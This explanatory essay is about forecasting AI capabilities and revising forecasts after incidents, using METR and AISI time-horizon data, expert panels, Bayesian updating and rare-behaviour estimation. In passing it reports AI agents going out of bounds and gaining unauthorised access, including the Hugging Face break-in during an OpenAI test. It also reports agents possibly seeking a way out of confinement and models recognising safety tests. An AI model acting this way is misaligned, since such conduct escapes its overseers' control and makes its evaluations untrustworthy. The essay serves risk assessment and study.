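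The broadest objection is that tests favour the work models do best. Most benchmarks use tidy tasks with answers a program can check, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they greatly overstate what models manage in practice. He relies on data from OpenAI and Google about their own staff's use of AI, where the tasks models could finish were much shorter than the benchmark trends predicted. Low success in daily work may be partly an elicitation problem, if staff give vague instructions or a small budget. But METR's November update supports part of Naam's case. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

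Naam's objection applies less to hacking, because a model usually learns quickly whether an attempt has worked and can use the result in its next one. A developer could therefore treat a model's benchmark scores as too high when deciding how much research to hand over to it, and as too low when deciding how securely to confine it during a hacking test.

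## Why do forecasts of the next model come out wrong?

An evaluation can only measure a model that already exists. Monitoring and confinement take time to build, so developers also have to forecast what the next model will be able to do. These forecasts can be wrong even when every score they are based on is accurate.

Many forecasters fit a curve to the scores of past models and extend it. Others estimate how much computing power the next model will use, then predict its ability from how much past models improved with more computing power. Some organisations poll experts. Developers can also consult their own plans and half-trained models, which outsiders rarely see. Anthropic had such early evidence for Mythos Preview, but it cited no forecast of the model's leap in hacking ability.

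### Extending a trend

Forecasters who extend a trend usually assume that ability grows by the same factor in every period of the same length. For time horizons, this gives

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

where h₀ is the best model's time horizon today, t is the number of months ahead, d is the doubling time in months, and h(t) is the horizon the forecaster expects after t months. If the best model can do two-hour tasks today and the horizon doubles every six months, the best model a year from now should manage eight-hour tasks.

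A forecaster can also turn the formula around to estimate when the horizon will reach some length H:

t = d × log₂(H / h₀)

A mistake in h₀ multiplies every later forecast by the same factor, while the error from a mistake in d grows the further ahead the forecast goes. The formula also assumes that d stays constant, which it may not.

### The UK institute's hacking estimates

The figures in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* show how quickly an estimate of d can go out of date. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its hacking tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. It then fitted an exponential curve to the results of the most capable models at each date.

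In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. The table compares the results of the two rates, starting from AISI's estimate that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

| | November estimate (8 months) | February estimate (4.7 months) |
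|---|---|---|
| Growth in one year | 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times | 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 times |
| Growth in two years | 8 times | About 34 times |
| Time for a 16-minute horizon to reach 8 hours | About 39 months | About 23 months |

Under the November estimate, eight-hour hacking tasks would come within reach 16 months later than under the February estimate, although the two estimates were made only three months apart.

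Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend, and it did not announce a third doubling time. It described its fitted curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

That caution was reasonable, because the two possibilities imply different forecasts. After a one-time jump, h₀ is higher but d is unchanged, so every later forecast rises by the same factor. If the trend has become faster, d is smaller and the old forecast falls further behind each month. Two models released close together aren't enough to tell which has happened. Epoch's cyber index put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend, but that result doesn't distinguish between the two possibilities either.

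AISI's tasks were also too easy to show how far ahead the two models were, because only six would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI could be more confident about the older trend, since leaving out any one model moved the estimated doubling time of 4.7 months only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range still implies growth by a factor of 5.3 to 7.6 a year.

Whether this was a jump or a trend matters less for a developer deciding how to confine its next model than for a five-year forecast, because in either case the next model would probably be better at hacking than the February trend implied. AISI warned that its evidence could not show when AI would reach any particular threshold, or how well these skills would work against defended systems.

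### Where the trend line starts

METR's work on software tasks shows that two people can make very different forecasts from the same data. In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three periods, all ending with the newest models. The right-hand column applies each doubling time to Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon expected a year after Opus 4.5 |
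|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | About 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | About 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | About 93 hours |

The last forecast is nearly five times the first. If progress has sped up, the long window gives too low a forecast because it averages recent years with slower ones. A short window follows the change but uses fewer models, so one or two unusual results can distort the forecast. For models since 2023, METR's confidence interval for the doubling time was 107 to 161 days, which means growth of between 4.8 and 10.6 times a year. METR later lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which would probably lengthen the shortest doubling time somewhat.

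Forecasts based on short windows can mislead. Lee pointed out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. In the extreme case, a forecaster who used just those two models would get a doubling time of two months and predict 64-fold growth in a year. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact.

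In this period, though, the long window did worse. METR's original paper, from March 2025, estimated a doubling time of about seven months, which implies growth of 2.4 times over nine months. Nine months later, one of the paper's main authors wrote in a note from METR (2026) that horizons had grown about sixfold, which implies a doubling time of about three and a half months. He also thought many people overstated how precise the measurements were.

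Forecasts also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged and revised its task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The two estimates used slightly different sets of models, and METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. A change in the test can therefore explain part of an apparent change in the pace of AI.

Forecasters must also choose h₀, the starting time horizon. For Opus 4.6, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours using all its tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available ones. At a four-month doubling time, that difference equals about three months of progress. The model's plausible range, 5 to 66 hours, spans about 15 months of progress.

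### Computing power and unreleased models

A forecast based only on computing power can be wrong if the relationship between computing power and ability changes. METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, suggests that this relationship can change. Using Anthropic's version of Epoch's general capabilities index, METR found that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up.

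METR thought that researchers' use of AI explained about 80% of the acceleration, though it stressed that this figure was very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI") also reports that METR gave two reasons its result might be too high: the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Dividing by a slow baseline makes normal progress look like acceleration, so the choice of window affects this result too.

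Others dispute the cause. Naam notes that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

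Secrecy also makes outsiders' forecasts lag, because outsiders fit trends to released models while developers already have better ones in-house. Infobae reports that Anthropic's published estimate of the acceleration was 1.7 times, and that METR's was higher because it included models Anthropic had not released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves itself) that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, though the internal results made that hard to maintain.

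Even people close to the subject had expected AI to speed up progress less than METR estimated. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's overall estimate was about 2 times, with a range of 1.3 to 3, so the top of Greenblatt's range is the bottom of METR's.

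Developers' own staff can also overestimate their models. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company equally. A developer's private forecast is valuable when it draws on early test results, and a poll of enthusiastic users is a poor substitute for those results.

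After METR's report, several forecasters moved up their predictions of when AI would take over AI research. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz warned that a small change in the rate of acceleration can move the expected date a great deal. Even without acceleration, if a threshold is five doublings away, increasing the doubling time d from four months to five delays reaching it by five months.

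### How expert panels have done

Panels of forecasters can consider things that a trend line leaves out, such as a chip shortage or a new training method. In 2024 Google DeepMind asked professional forecasters to predict when models would do well on its tests of dangerous abilities, including hacking. Two years later Mythos Preview got a perfect score on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. By then a larger panel was making monthly forecasts.

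The Forecasting Research Institute, co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, runs that panel. The institute had recruited 339 experts when it launched the panel in November 2025, according to its posts at the time. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with a strong record in prediction contests. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) described the panel's first results and found that most of its forecasts were far more conservative than AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

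Some short-term forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel quickly proved too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

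The error looks smaller when measured in problems solved. A reader's comment below the post points out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of 15 problems, while the four leading models at the time of the survey had solved three between them. The experts were still wrong about the score, but two extra problems are weak evidence that AI had made five years' progress in a few weeks.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel to forecast the length of the software tasks that models would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The best published figure was 1.5 hours.

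| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| General public | 3 hours |
| METR's estimate for Mythos Preview, added on 8 May | 3 hours 6 minutes |

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the public's forecast had come true before the survey closed, and that the other two had almost come true with more than seven months to go. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling about every seven months. That matches METR's original estimate, which its newer data had already superseded. The experts may not have reasoned this way, but their forecast looks like one based on the long window.

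The forecasters also expected progress to slow down later. The median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would reach a time horizon of eight hours at 80% success by 2030, and the superforecasters' median was 2028. If time horizons doubled every four months, models would go from Mythos Preview's horizon to eight hours in less than six months.

In an earlier study, the institute found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three tests, covering competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. Superforecasters had also given AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. One unlikely event doesn't prove that a forecaster was careless, but several misses in the same direction are probably not bad luck.

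People who follow AI closely have done better. Epoch AI examined a survey in which 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, predicted what the best scores would be at the end of 2025.

| Test | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 matches human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
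| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

The respondents' largest error was in forecasting hacking scores. Epoch suggested two reasons, based on the few dozen who explained their answers. Some had not extended the existing trend, and others thought developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. The second group was predicting what developers would publish, so its forecast is weak evidence of what it thought models could do.

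The same difficulty affects predictions about safety thresholds. Survey respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its biological risk rating from medium to high in 2025, and OpenAI did. Epoch thought the main mistake was to underestimate how much models could help novices. But OpenAI's rating was a precaution, so respondents also had to guess how cautious the company would be.

### Forecasts that were too high

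The survey's forecasts were too high for only one of the five scores, SWE-bench Verified. Respondents expected developers to train hard for that test and thought its problems suited the newest models. Epoch doubted that faulty problems explained the shortfall, since it estimated that only 5–10% of them had errors. But OpenAI's audit found serious faults in about 82 of the 500 problems, so they may explain part of the shortfall.

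Altman and Zuckerberg also admitted in the summer of 2026 that they had expected faster progress, although Altman was speaking mainly of the economy. On model progress, Epoch's general index is some evidence that new models have not constantly surprised forecasters. Naam notes that its scores have risen steadily for years. A forecaster who extended that trend would therefore have been wrong less often than one who looked only at hacking.

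A steady rise in the index can still reflect fast progress. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon, so a steady 15 points a year would mean three doublings a year, an eightfold increase. Because the index averages many skills, it can also rise smoothly while one of them improves sharply.

Naam's main argument is that such forecasts fail outside benchmarks. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam used OpenAI's data on research tasks that its staff gave to models. From January to July 2026, the models succeeded without human help 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. Even on shorter tasks, they succeeded only 86% of the time. AI 2027, a well-known scenario published in 2025, had predicted that by July 2026 models would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 11 hours, some 44 times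 as long.

The same scenario looks much more accurate when judged by benchmarks. Using his rule of thumb, Naam estimated a horizon of about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September. By that measure, AI 2027 was only a couple of months early. It overestimated AI either slightly or enormously, depending on which kind of task it was meant to predict.

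Naam updated his comparison in November with adjusted figures of 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam attributes part of that gap to METR's human times, since a specialist might work up to ten times faster than the people METR hires. If specialists were ten times faster, a gap of three or four times would remain. At a doubling time of four months, benchmarks would then be roughly seven or eight months ahead of real research work.

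But Naam also found that the gap was growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. A growing gap is a stronger objection than a fixed one because it would mean that d is wrong for research work, whereas a fixed gap would delay every milestone by the same amount. However, five months is a short window, with the same weaknesses as METR's. Staff may also give models harder jobs as the models improve, so success rates could stay flat while ability rises.

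One likely reason for the difference is how developers train models. Much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers and works best when a program can check them. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that the method is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, such as when choosing a research direction. In METR's November update, models were still improving exponentially on some tasks but were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

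A developer should therefore not extend one trend line to every kind of work. In September, Naam wrote that forecasters "have repeatedly underestimated AI progress" and that he "could well be next."

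## How should a forecast be revised after an incident?

Forecasts have been both too low and too high, so a developer that raises every estimate after a bad surprise may only replace underestimates with overestimates. In a more careful revision, the developer records the original forecast, decides what kind of mistake the incident is evidence of, updates the estimate, retests old and new models under the same conditions, and issues a new forecast with a range that reflects what went wrong.

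This sequence combines existing methods with new ones. It is not an established standard, and nobody has tried all the steps together. Several parts come from published work on AI risk, including Bayesian updating, logs of assumptions and ways to estimate rare behaviour. Matching each kind of mistake to a different part of the forecast and applying a correction for past errors to AI time horizons are both new, though the correction uses standard statistics.

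### Record the old forecast

Once people know what happened, they tend to misremember what they expected. A developer should copy out the old forecast before anyone discusses the cause of the incident. The copy should include the date, the quantity forecast, the probability or range, and the conditions the forecaster had in mind. When Brockman wrote that OpenAI had underestimated its models, he gave no earlier estimate, so outsiders can't work out how large the error was.

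Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. On 1 December AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. Because the forecast had a clear test and a date, anyone could see that it was wrong. But as Engadget reported it, the forecast had no probability, so readers can't tell whether AISI made a serious error, as it would have if it had been 95% sure, or had ordinary bad luck, as it would have if it had been 60% sure.

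The record should also list the forecast's assumptions. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) recommended logging each assumption with its evidence and a confidence level, so that it is immediately clear which ones new information puts in doubt. A log for OpenAI's July test might have included "agents cannot take control of the package service" and "each agent works alone". OpenAI's responders disproved the first on 5 July, six days before the break-in at Hugging Face began.

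### Decide what the incident is evidence of

The four kinds of mistake require changes to different parts of a forecast. The table uses the time-horizon formula, where h₀ is the best model's horizon today and d is the doubling time.

| What the developer got wrong | What to change | What to leave alone, unless other evidence bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests missed an ability | The starting point h₀, and older models' scores if they had the same weak tests | The doubling time d |
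| The forecast of the next model was too low | The doubling time d, or a one-time jump in h₀ | The current model's score |
| The effect of a known ability | The score at which the developer expects real harm | The forecast of scores |
| The model's propensity | The expected rate of misbehaviour | The forecast of ability |

An OpenAI forecaster who responded to the July break-in only by raising the ability forecast would have missed the likelier mistakes, because the evidence points mainly to errors in forecasting propensity and effect.

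*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the causes of incidents into the design of the system, influences from its surroundings, and the mental demands of the task, such as understanding a request correctly. To tell these causes apart, investigators need logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system, access to it, and information about its tools. A company that deletes its logs after a month won't have the records it needs for an incident it discovers two months after it happened.

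The cause of an incident also determines how widely its lesson applies. In *RiskLens* (2026), a study of people who used past incidents to assess new products, participants judged an incident relevant only when they could explain how the same failure might arise in the new product. Suppose agents escape through a flaw in one company's package service. A company with no such service can disregard that flaw, but its own agents might also look for a way out when they get stuck.

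### Update the estimate

Forecasters can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how far to revise a forecast after an incident. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods because they combine expert judgement with limited new data. Forecasters use expert judgement to set the *prior*, the probability before the new evidence, and the theorem to calculate the *posterior*, the probability afterwards. They must also estimate how likely the incident was if the model had reached the higher level, and how likely it was if the model had not.

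The following example uses invented numbers. Before an incident, a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is at the higher of two capability levels. It judges that an incident like this one had a 50% chance of happening if the model is at the higher level and a 5% chance if it is at the lower one. The posterior is

(0.50 × 0.10) / (0.50 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.050 / 0.095 ≈ 53%

A colleague accepts the 10% and the 50% but thinks the incident was 25% likely even at the lower level, because the test environment was badly defended. She gets

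(0.50 × 0.10) / (0.50 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90) = 0.050 / 0.275 ≈ 18%

The developer now thinks the model is probably at the higher level, and she thinks it probably isn't. They disagree only because they have different estimates of how likely the incident would be if the model were at the lower level.

| Chance of the incident at the lower level | Probability that the model is at the higher level |
|---|---|
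| 1% | 85% |
| 5% | 53% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 10% (no change) |

The size of the revision depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods. In the first calculation, the incident was ten times as likely at the higher level, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 10:9. In the second, it was only twice as likely, so they rise to 2:9. People can easily disagree fivefold about a small probability, but they have less room to disagree about the 50% probability of the incident at the higher level. Raising that to 80% in the first calculation would lift the developer's answer only from 53% to 64%.

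Epoch AI argues that the abilities behind the July break-in should not have surprised anyone, which would mean a high number in the left-hand column. If models already rated High could be expected to do this, the break-in is little evidence that they had reached Critical.

The prior can also be disputed. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026), which covers harm from automated systems in general, suggests basing the prior on the rate of harm in the same field and refining it as incident data build up. Nobody has a long record of models crossing capability thresholds, so a developer's prior of 10% is mostly judgement. The developer should also show the results for priors of 5% and 20%, which are 34% and 71% with its original likelihoods.

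The two colleagues may not need to agree before they act. Suppose the harm from leaving a higher-level model unprotected would be 20 times the burden of stronger safeguards. The safeguards are then worth having whenever the probability that the model is at the higher level exceeds 5%, so both colleagues should want them, and should have wanted them before the incident. If the harm would be only four times the burden, the threshold is 25% and their dispute matters. A precaution can therefore be reasonable without any change of estimate. *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter controls while it still called its assessment preliminary.

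### Correct the forecast by its past errors

Bayes' theorem suits a question with two possible answers. When the forecast is a quantity, such as a time horizon, a developer can revise it based on the size of its own past errors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it has made three forecasts and seen three results.

| Forecast | Result | Result divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 3 hours | 1.50 |
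| 4 hours | 7 hours | 1.75 |
| 8 hours | 15 hours | 1.88 |

The typical error is the geometric mean of the ratios, which is the cube root of their product:

(1.50 × 1.75 × 1.875)^(1/3) ≈ 1.7

If the same method now gives a forecast of 16 hours, the corrected forecast is 16 × 1.7, or about 27 hours. The geometric mean is the right average because errors in a growing quantity multiply. A forecast that is half the result and one that is double it should cancel out, which they would not do with an ordinary average.

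Three ratios give a poor idea of how much such errors vary. If the logarithms of the errors follow a normal distribution, a 95% range for the next result extends 4.3 standard errors each way, instead of the usual two or so, because there are only three data points. The range here is about 15 to 48 hours, which just includes the uncorrected 16. Ten past errors with the same spread would narrow it to about 21 to 36 hours.

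Even the wide range assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. The three ratios in the table rise each time. This may be chance, or it may be a sign that progress is speeding up, in which case 1.7 is too low. The three results may also share a cause, such as one badly chosen set of tasks, and would then carry less information than three independent results.

A developer should also avoid correcting for the same error twice. The forecaster in this example kept doubling the old forecasts and ignored the results, and the 1.7 measures the error of that method. Doubling the latest result of 15 hours gives a forecast of 30 hours. Multiplying that by 1.7 would give 51 hours, which is wrong because the forecaster has dropped the old method. Doubling the latest result each time would have produced forecasts of 6 and 14 hours for results of 7 and 15, so the results were typically about 1.1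 times the forecasts. That suggests a corrected forecast of about 34 hours.

Repeated revisions in the same direction are a warning sign. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* ("Two OpenAI models have autonomously compromised 'Zero Energy'"), from the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, reports that AISI raised its forecasts of hacking ability throughout 2026 and that progress still exceeded them. A forecaster who can predict that the next revision will also be upward has reason to raise the forecast further now.

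### Test the old models again

If better elicitation shows that the newest model can do more than its developer thought, the developer may have underrated older models too. The next example, also invented, shows what goes wrong if the developer retests only the newest model.

| | Old elicitation | New elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Newer model | 4 hours | 8 hours |

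With the new elicitation, the older model's time horizon is 4 hours and the newer model's is 8, so a third model should reach about 16. With the old elicitation, the horizons are 2 and 4 hours, which gives the right growth rate but too low a forecast, 8 hours. Someone who compares the older model's original 2 hours with the newer model's 8 finds fourfold growth and forecasts 32 hours, mistaking the gain from better elicitation for faster progress. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it avoided this error by re-estimating the older models' horizons.

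Irregular published results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same sets of hacking tests. The figures come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

The success rate rose by a factor of 2 to 4.5, depending on the test, so these results don't give a single growth rate. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, so the labels may not match what is difficult for models, or there may have been too few tasks to tell. Both models scored zero on the Elite challenges, so those results don't show which came closer to solving them.

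AISI also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, and it failed every time. Without that comparison, AISI could not have told whether the Astra models were better or the test was easier than it had believed. The test was in fact easier than intended. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that a setup error started the Astra models "from a position of assumed compromise", with more access to internal systems than planned. AISI's forecast was for a harder test, so some of the error came from the test rather than the forecast. AISI plans to try both starting positions in the next version, which should show how much.

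Other conditions affect how far the result should move a forecast. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had no staff or AI responding to attacks, had one standard Windows protection switched off, and ran software patched only to a date before September 2026. These conditions make the result weaker evidence about real companies. AISI also said that better scaffolding, larger budgets or a human guide could have improved the models' performance, so the result may understate what the models can do.

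Another test can do more than argument to settle the dispute between the developer's 53% and the colleague's 18%. Suppose the developer repeats the incident in a sealed copy of the environment, adding defences that only a higher-level model should get past. The developer expects a higher-level model to succeed 90% of the time and a lower-level one 20%. If the model succeeds, the developer's probability that it is higher-level rises from 53% to 83%, and the colleague's rises from 18% to 50%. If it fails, the probabilities fall to 12% and 3%. These numbers are invented too, but they show that only a failure would nearly end the disagreement.

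Developers withdraw old models, so retesting them isn't always possible. When it is, a scaffold built for a new model may work badly with an older one, which would make growth look faster than it was.

### Estimate behaviour too rare to appear in tests

When a forecast was wrong about a model's propensity to misbehave, the developer has to test how often the model does so. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* ("OpenAI has released GPT-6 Cyber, an AI model for cybersecurity") describes such a test, which OpenAI modelled on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Cyber went out of bounds in about 5% of cases and GPT-6 Cyber in fewer than 1%. Between the two models, the score on ExploitGym rose from 32.1% to 48.5%. A forecaster should therefore have raised the estimate of ability and lowered the estimate of propensity, though cautiously, because OpenAI worries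 that models recognise such tests.

A rate below 1% may still be too high. If 1,200 agents each had a one-in-1,000 chance of going out of bounds, there would be a 70% chance that at least one did. A developer would need about 300 clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to be equally confident that it is below one in 1,000. Anthropic's review in July found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of catching a case.

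Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, found a way to get more out of small tests. A prompt that produces a safe answer may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one, and that chance is measurable. The researchers estimated it for each prompt in a test and looked at the riskiest prompts. As the number of prompts n grows, the riskiest one is likely to be worse, and the researchers found that its chance p of producing the behaviour roughly follows

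−ln p = K × n^(−b)

where K and b are constants that the researchers fitted to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 0.01% chance and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. Then −ln p has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter, and the formula says that it falls by a quarter with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of prompts | Chance of the behaviour from the riskiest prompt | |
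|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | forecast |

These invented numbers illustrate why a thousand uneventful tests may be poor evidence about the risk across a million uses. To check the method, Jones and colleagues used a sample of 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst prompt among 90,000. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler statistical model underestimated it 72% of the time. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so theirs leans towards caution.

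The method assumes that real use resembles the test, only on a larger scale. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behaviour, and they simulated deployments at most a thousand times the size of the test. They used multiple-choice questions to examine power-seeking and a model's attempts to copy itself elsewhere, and warned that the answers might not reflect behaviour in open-ended situations. The Hugging Face agents worked for hours and influenced one another, so a developer would have to validate the method again in that setting before trusting it.

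Measuring such small chances takes a lot of computing power. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five small, openly available models 313 harmful questions. When asked each question once, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When asked each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. To avoid so many repetitions, the researchers altered a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collected answers from that version, and corrected for how much more likely it was than the original to give them. For example, if the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives it half the time, each harmful answer counts as only 1/5,000. With 250 harmful answers in 500 tries, the estimate is (250 / 5,000) / 500, which is one in 10,000.

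This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the same question repeatedly, but it requires access to the model's internal workings, which a developer has and an outside tester usually does not. Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a question could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be misleading for another.

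### Reissue the forecast with a range and a safety margin

The new forecast should be a distribution, not one corrected number. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts estimate each factor in a chain leading to harm, such as the number of attackers and their chance of success at each stage, and say how unsure they are. A computer then draws a value for every factor and combines them, thousands of times, to produce a distribution of possible outcomes. A developer could do the same after an incident. For example, it might think there is a 53% chance that its model is at the higher level, in which case the next model will reach about 40 hours, and a 47% chance that the next model will reach 16 hours. The average, about 29 hours, describes neither case, so the developer should publish both cases with their probabilities.

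Even a very wide range can be useful for planning. A developer deciding how tightly to confine its next model can plan for the upper end, 48 hours in the earlier example, and relax the controls if tests justify it. The forecast should also list the events that would prompt a revision. Workshop participants quoted in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* could not agree on how often to update, but they generally agreed that changes in the evidence, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, should prompt an update, because a fixed calendar leads to too little updating in fast periods and wasted work in slow ones.

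Developers then have to turn the range into a safety margin. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, is a useful historical example because it gave numbers. It required tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that training would have needed without any improvements in method. It also required tests every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic aimed to set its tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would be a real concern. In the worst case, a model would fall just short of the trigger at one test and have four times the effective compute by the next, still a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

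By that arithmetic, the buffer was adequate only if testers elicited the model's abilities well. In December 2023, three months after the policy appeared, Davidson and colleagues estimated that most low-cost improvements made after training improved a model more than a fivefold increase in computing power would. If the testers overlooked one such improvement, the fourfold interval and the fivefold gap would multiply to a factor of 20, well above the buffer of six. Anthropic tried to prevent this by testing with nearly its best techniques and by counting any ability that further work could bring out for less than 1% of the cost of training.

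Under the 2023 policy, if a released model turned out to have been under-elicited and could pass the tests after all, Anthropic would also stop offering it to new customers, check existing uses for serious risks and carry out a detailed post-mortem. Before training each model, Anthropic would forecast its abilities, including the chance that it would reach the next safety level, but these forecasts were internal, so outsiders could not check them. Anthropic's July 2026 policy instead calls for public reports every three to six months, which must consider whether certain earlier decisions still look reasonable in light of new information.

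A developer can also use the doubling time to express a margin as time. Suppose harm becomes likely at a horizon of 40 hours, new safeguards take six months to build, the horizon doubles every four months, and better elicitation might double the measured horizon. The horizon will grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, while the developer builds the safeguards, and the possible elicitation gap doubles that factor to 5.7. The developer should start building when it measures a horizon of 40 / 5.7, or about 7 hours. If the horizon doubles every three months, it should start at 5 hours.

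### Where a revision can go wrong

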